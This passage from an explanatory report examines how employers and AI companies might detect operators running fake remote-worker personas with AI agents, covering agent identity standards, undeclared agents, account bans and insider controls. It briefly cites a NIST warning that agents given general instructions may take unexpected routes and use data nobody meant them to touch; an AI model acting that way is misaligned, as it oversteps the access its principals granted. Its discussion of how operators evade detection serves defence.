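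*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outside parties to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action. The reliability of the second check depends on how well someone verified the person's identity. The proposed delegation could rest on an email account, an employer's user account or a stronger digital identity.

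If Weaver delegates work to an agent, the agent can be traced only to the Weaver persona. An operator with five personas can have five email accounts and five properly registered agents. Tracing an agent to a real person requires an identity check behind the account, which is why South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with personhood credentials. Even with that check, the person identified may be a facilitator rather than the operator.

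Agent credentials could occasionally link personas directly. If agents working for Weaver and for another employee present the same key, one party probably set up both. But keys are easy to create, so a careful operator would use a new one for each persona. Honest colleagues may also share an agent. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that serve a whole team, so a team might run one under a single member's name. A shared key is a good reason to ask who set the agent up.

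### Standards and products so far

Much of this technology already exists, because companies have long used similar passes to let one program act on a person's account in another. The usual standard is OAuth, which lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's appointments without learning their password. South and colleagues built their 2025 proposal on OAuth. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect AI models to outside tools, originally had no authentication but later also adopted OAuth.

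South judges that these methods work well inside one organisation. They may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, works unattended for long periods or acts for several people at once.

NIST has moved slowly on agent identity. In February 2026, its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate existing standards on agents. (This is Harold Booth of NIST, not the FBI agent in the Didenko case.) Booth and his colleagues asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's approval. NIST then published a warning about poor practice in August and a set of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. The concept paper drew more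 than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a conference session on 10 November that still described the demonstration as planned.

Standards engineers are still settling what an agent's identity is. At the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, participants discussed whether an identifier should name a piece of software or one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), an identity consultant who attended, argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that many services may not need to identify the agent at all, because knowing which software sent a request does little to help them decide whether to allow it.

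Companies have moved faster, particularly on shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of one purchase; the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe; and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia has added controls on agents' identity, authority and access to a safety platform. But in March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people expected more of these systems than anyone had implemented.

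Little of this work is designed to help an employer who suspects a worker. The payment protocols protect shops and their customers. The NIST project would cover agents that a company deploys itself, but not external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind an operator would bring.

### The agent nobody declares

An agent identifier works only if someone registers the agent. Weaver's operator can let an agent sign in with Weaver's password, or run it on another computer and paste the results into the laptop. The insurer's systems receive the correct password and record Weaver's name, as they would if he had done the work himself. South points out that agents that operate a screen and mouse bypass the controls companies place on connections between programs. These agents use the same buttons as a human, without needing a separate credential.

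According to NIST, it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and company passwords, and to run agents on their own computers with their own accounts. An employer that treated every such case as a sign of fraud would mostly accuse honest staff who were in a hurry.

NIST concludes that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path" for consumers, and the same reasoning applies to staff. If the insurer offers a good agent that takes two minutes to set up, honest workers have little reason to secretly use a different one. The insurer can then exclude the approved agent's activity when it searches its logs for signs of automation.

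As an invented example, suppose that 90 in 100 personas and 50 in 100 honest workers show signs of an undeclared agent. The sign is then only 1.8 times as likely from a persona as from an honest worker. If the insurer offers an approved agent and the share of honest workers showing the sign falls to 2 in 100, the ratio rises to 45. But in a company with 10,000 remote workers, five of them personas, a search would still flag about 200 honest workers and four or five personas, so an undeclared agent would justify only a conversation.

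A clear rule that workers must declare their AI agents also lets the employer act without first proving who a worker is. An undeclared agent breaches the rule whatever the worker's name or nationality, and the employer can apply the rule equally to everyone. If an honest employee breaks it for the first time, a sensible response might be to help them register the agent.

An operator can obey the rule. The approved agent would write Weaver's code just as it would write Dana's, and the insurer would keep paying him. But the insurer would have a record of the operator's instructions, which it could compare with other workers' instructions. Declared agents therefore make the work easier to examine but do not show that a persona is false.

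### What an AI company can see

An operator who works as five personas for five employers may use one AI account for all of them. The company that provides the AI model would then have five names, five résumés and code from five companies under that account, while each employer knows of only one worker.

Many honest customers partly resemble an operator running several worker identities. A freelancer may write code for five clients but normally uses one name. A résumé writer handles dozens of names but does not go on to do the jobs. An account that applies for work under several names and then does continuing work under each is much harder to explain innocently. The requests that Anthropic simulates from its investigation of North Korean workers include questions about which country a name suits and what an Australian phone number looks like, which would be odd questions from an Australian.

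Anthropic's published cases suggest that most detection starts outside the company. It found the North Korean workers' accounts through public reporting, then found more through information that other organisations shared privately. It banned the accounts and improved its tools for checking activity on its service against known indicators, such as internet addresses that investigators have already tied to a group. In its public summary, Anthropic says it shared its findings with the authorities but does not mention warning the employers.

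Anthropic estimates that an operator using AI can likely hold several jobs at once, but does not say how many jobs or personas it found per account. It is therefore unclear whether any AI company has used its unusual view of users' activity to identify one operator behind workers at several employers.

A different North Korean group, which sends software developers fake job offers that carry malware, provides a clearer example of accounts linked to one party. On 22 October 2024 it created four Claude accounts, and Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them immediately. The group abandoned the other two, and none of the four sent a prompt. The group had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, which probably explains the quick bans. By contrast, a Chinese hacking group used Claude over a nine-month campaign before an investigator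 found it in a one-off search. Matching known indicators works quickly against operators who reuse infrastructure, but much less well against new operators.

OpenAI also reported in 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently connected to the same kind of job fraud. Microsoft, which provides email and login services as well as AI, says it has disrupted thousands of accounts associated with fraudulent IT workers and works with other platforms to limit misuse. But after a ban, Weaver would still be on the insurer's payroll, and his operator could switch to another AI company the same day.

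### Where an AI company's view ends

An operator can open a separate account for each persona, so five personas look to the AI company like five customers with one job each. The company can link these accounts only if they share something such as a payment card, device or network, which is the same problem an employer faces when comparing payroll records.

Resellers also hide the customer, because many products send their users' requests on to a model that another company runs. For example, when the three developers at Eldritch and García's fake start-up used Cursor, Cursor's maker would have known which customer sent a request, but the company running the model might have seen only Cursor's account. Likewise, if each employer gives its staff an approved agent, requests from an operator with five jobs arrive under five employers' contracts.

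Some operators may not need an AI company's service, because developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained models for anyone to download. An operator who runs one on a private computer leaves no records with a provider and has no account to ban. The operator has to buy or rent the hardware, so the cost per persona is lower for a large cell than for a small one.

Privacy limits what an AI company should look for, even in data it can see. People tell AI systems about illnesses, debts and plans to change jobs. Some business customers pay for contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their prompts. Anthropic's Clio tool finds patterns of use while protecting customers' privacy, and it led investigators to a Russian-speaking malware developer. A similar search could flag accounts used to hold jobs under several names without an analyst reading every customer's conversations.

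Flanagan worries that agent identifiers could also let separate services piece together one person's activities, much as advertisers track people across websites. Her example is someone looking for a new contract who doesn't want their current clients to know. As with personhood credentials, an identifier that stayed the same at every employer would expose honest people with two jobs as well as operators, and one that differed between employers would hide both.

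A company that bans accounts on behaviour alone is likely to ban innocent ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has 100 million accounts, of which operators control 3,000. Its software flags 80 percent of the operators' accounts and 1 in 10,000 of the others. That makes 2,400 operators' accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about four in five bans would be wrong.

The company could ban only the flagged accounts that also used an internet address already tied to such operators. If 40 percent of operators' accounts and 1 in 1,000 others did so, it would ban 960 operators' accounts and about 10 innocent ones, but miss more than two-thirds of the operators. Honest people who use the same VPN as the operators could add to the mistaken bans.

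In its description of the North Korean case, Anthropic gives neither the number of accounts it banned nor an estimate of how many bans were mistaken. A freelancer who loses access to an AI tool may lose clients, so banned customers need a way to appeal to a person.

### Controls that work without knowing the operator

An employer can also limit the damage from a worker it has wrongly trusted, using controls that don't depend on detecting the operator. These controls work the same way whether the worker is a person or an agent.

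The insurer can begin by giving Weaver only the access his task requires, a principle called *least privilege*. To repair the claims form, he needs only one codebase and some invented customer records. NIST warns that agents make broad access more dangerous, because an agent given a general instruction may try unexpected routes and use data nobody meant it to touch. An agent's permissions should therefore never exceed those of the worker it acts for. Narrow access also gives a security team time to watch a suspect before acting, as Amazon's team did.

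Review before release means someone other than the author checks each change before customers use it. This can catch faulty or harmful code no matter who wrote it, but the reviewer must really be a different party. If the three personas at Company C in the Wang case had worked on one team, they could have approved one another's changes.

Choosing reviewers at random does little to stop an operator from using one persona to approve another's changes. If one operator runs two personas on a team of ten, a change submitted by one has a one-in-nine chance of being reviewed by the other. Over 20 such changes, the chance of this happening at least once is about 90 percent. If every change needed two reviewers, at least one would always be someone other than the operator, unless the operator had a third persona on the team. For the most sensitive code, the company could require a reviewer whose identity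 it has checked in person.

Employers can also make new staff wait for access to sensitive data. At Company C, Christopher M. lasted less than three months after applying, and Lan Duc N. less than four. A 90-day wait would have kept Christopher M. away from sensitive files altogether and left Lan Duc N. a few weeks with them at most. But a persona that stayed two years would lose only about an eighth of the time in which it could take data.

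Microsoft advises companies to treat fraudulent hires as an insider risk and to watch for unusual access and slow, steady misuse of permissions the worker legitimately holds. This monitoring is easier when permissions are narrow, because any attempt to go beyond them stands out.

| Control | What it limits | What still gets through | Cost to honest staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | Theft from other systems | Anything the task itself displays, including by screen recording | Requests and delays when the task changes |
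| Review before release | Faulty or harmful changes | Copied data, and changes that another persona approves | Slower releases |
| Waiting period for sensitive data | Theft early in the job | Theft by personas that last longer | New staff cannot do some of their work |

None of these controls protects the payroll. The insurer would pay Weaver's full salary even if he never saw a real customer record, and it could still face a sanctions penalty if his operator turned out to be North Korean. The controls might prolong the payments, since colleagues have little reason to look closely at a persona who does acceptable work and handles nothing important. To protect the payroll, the insurer still has to find out who is being paid.
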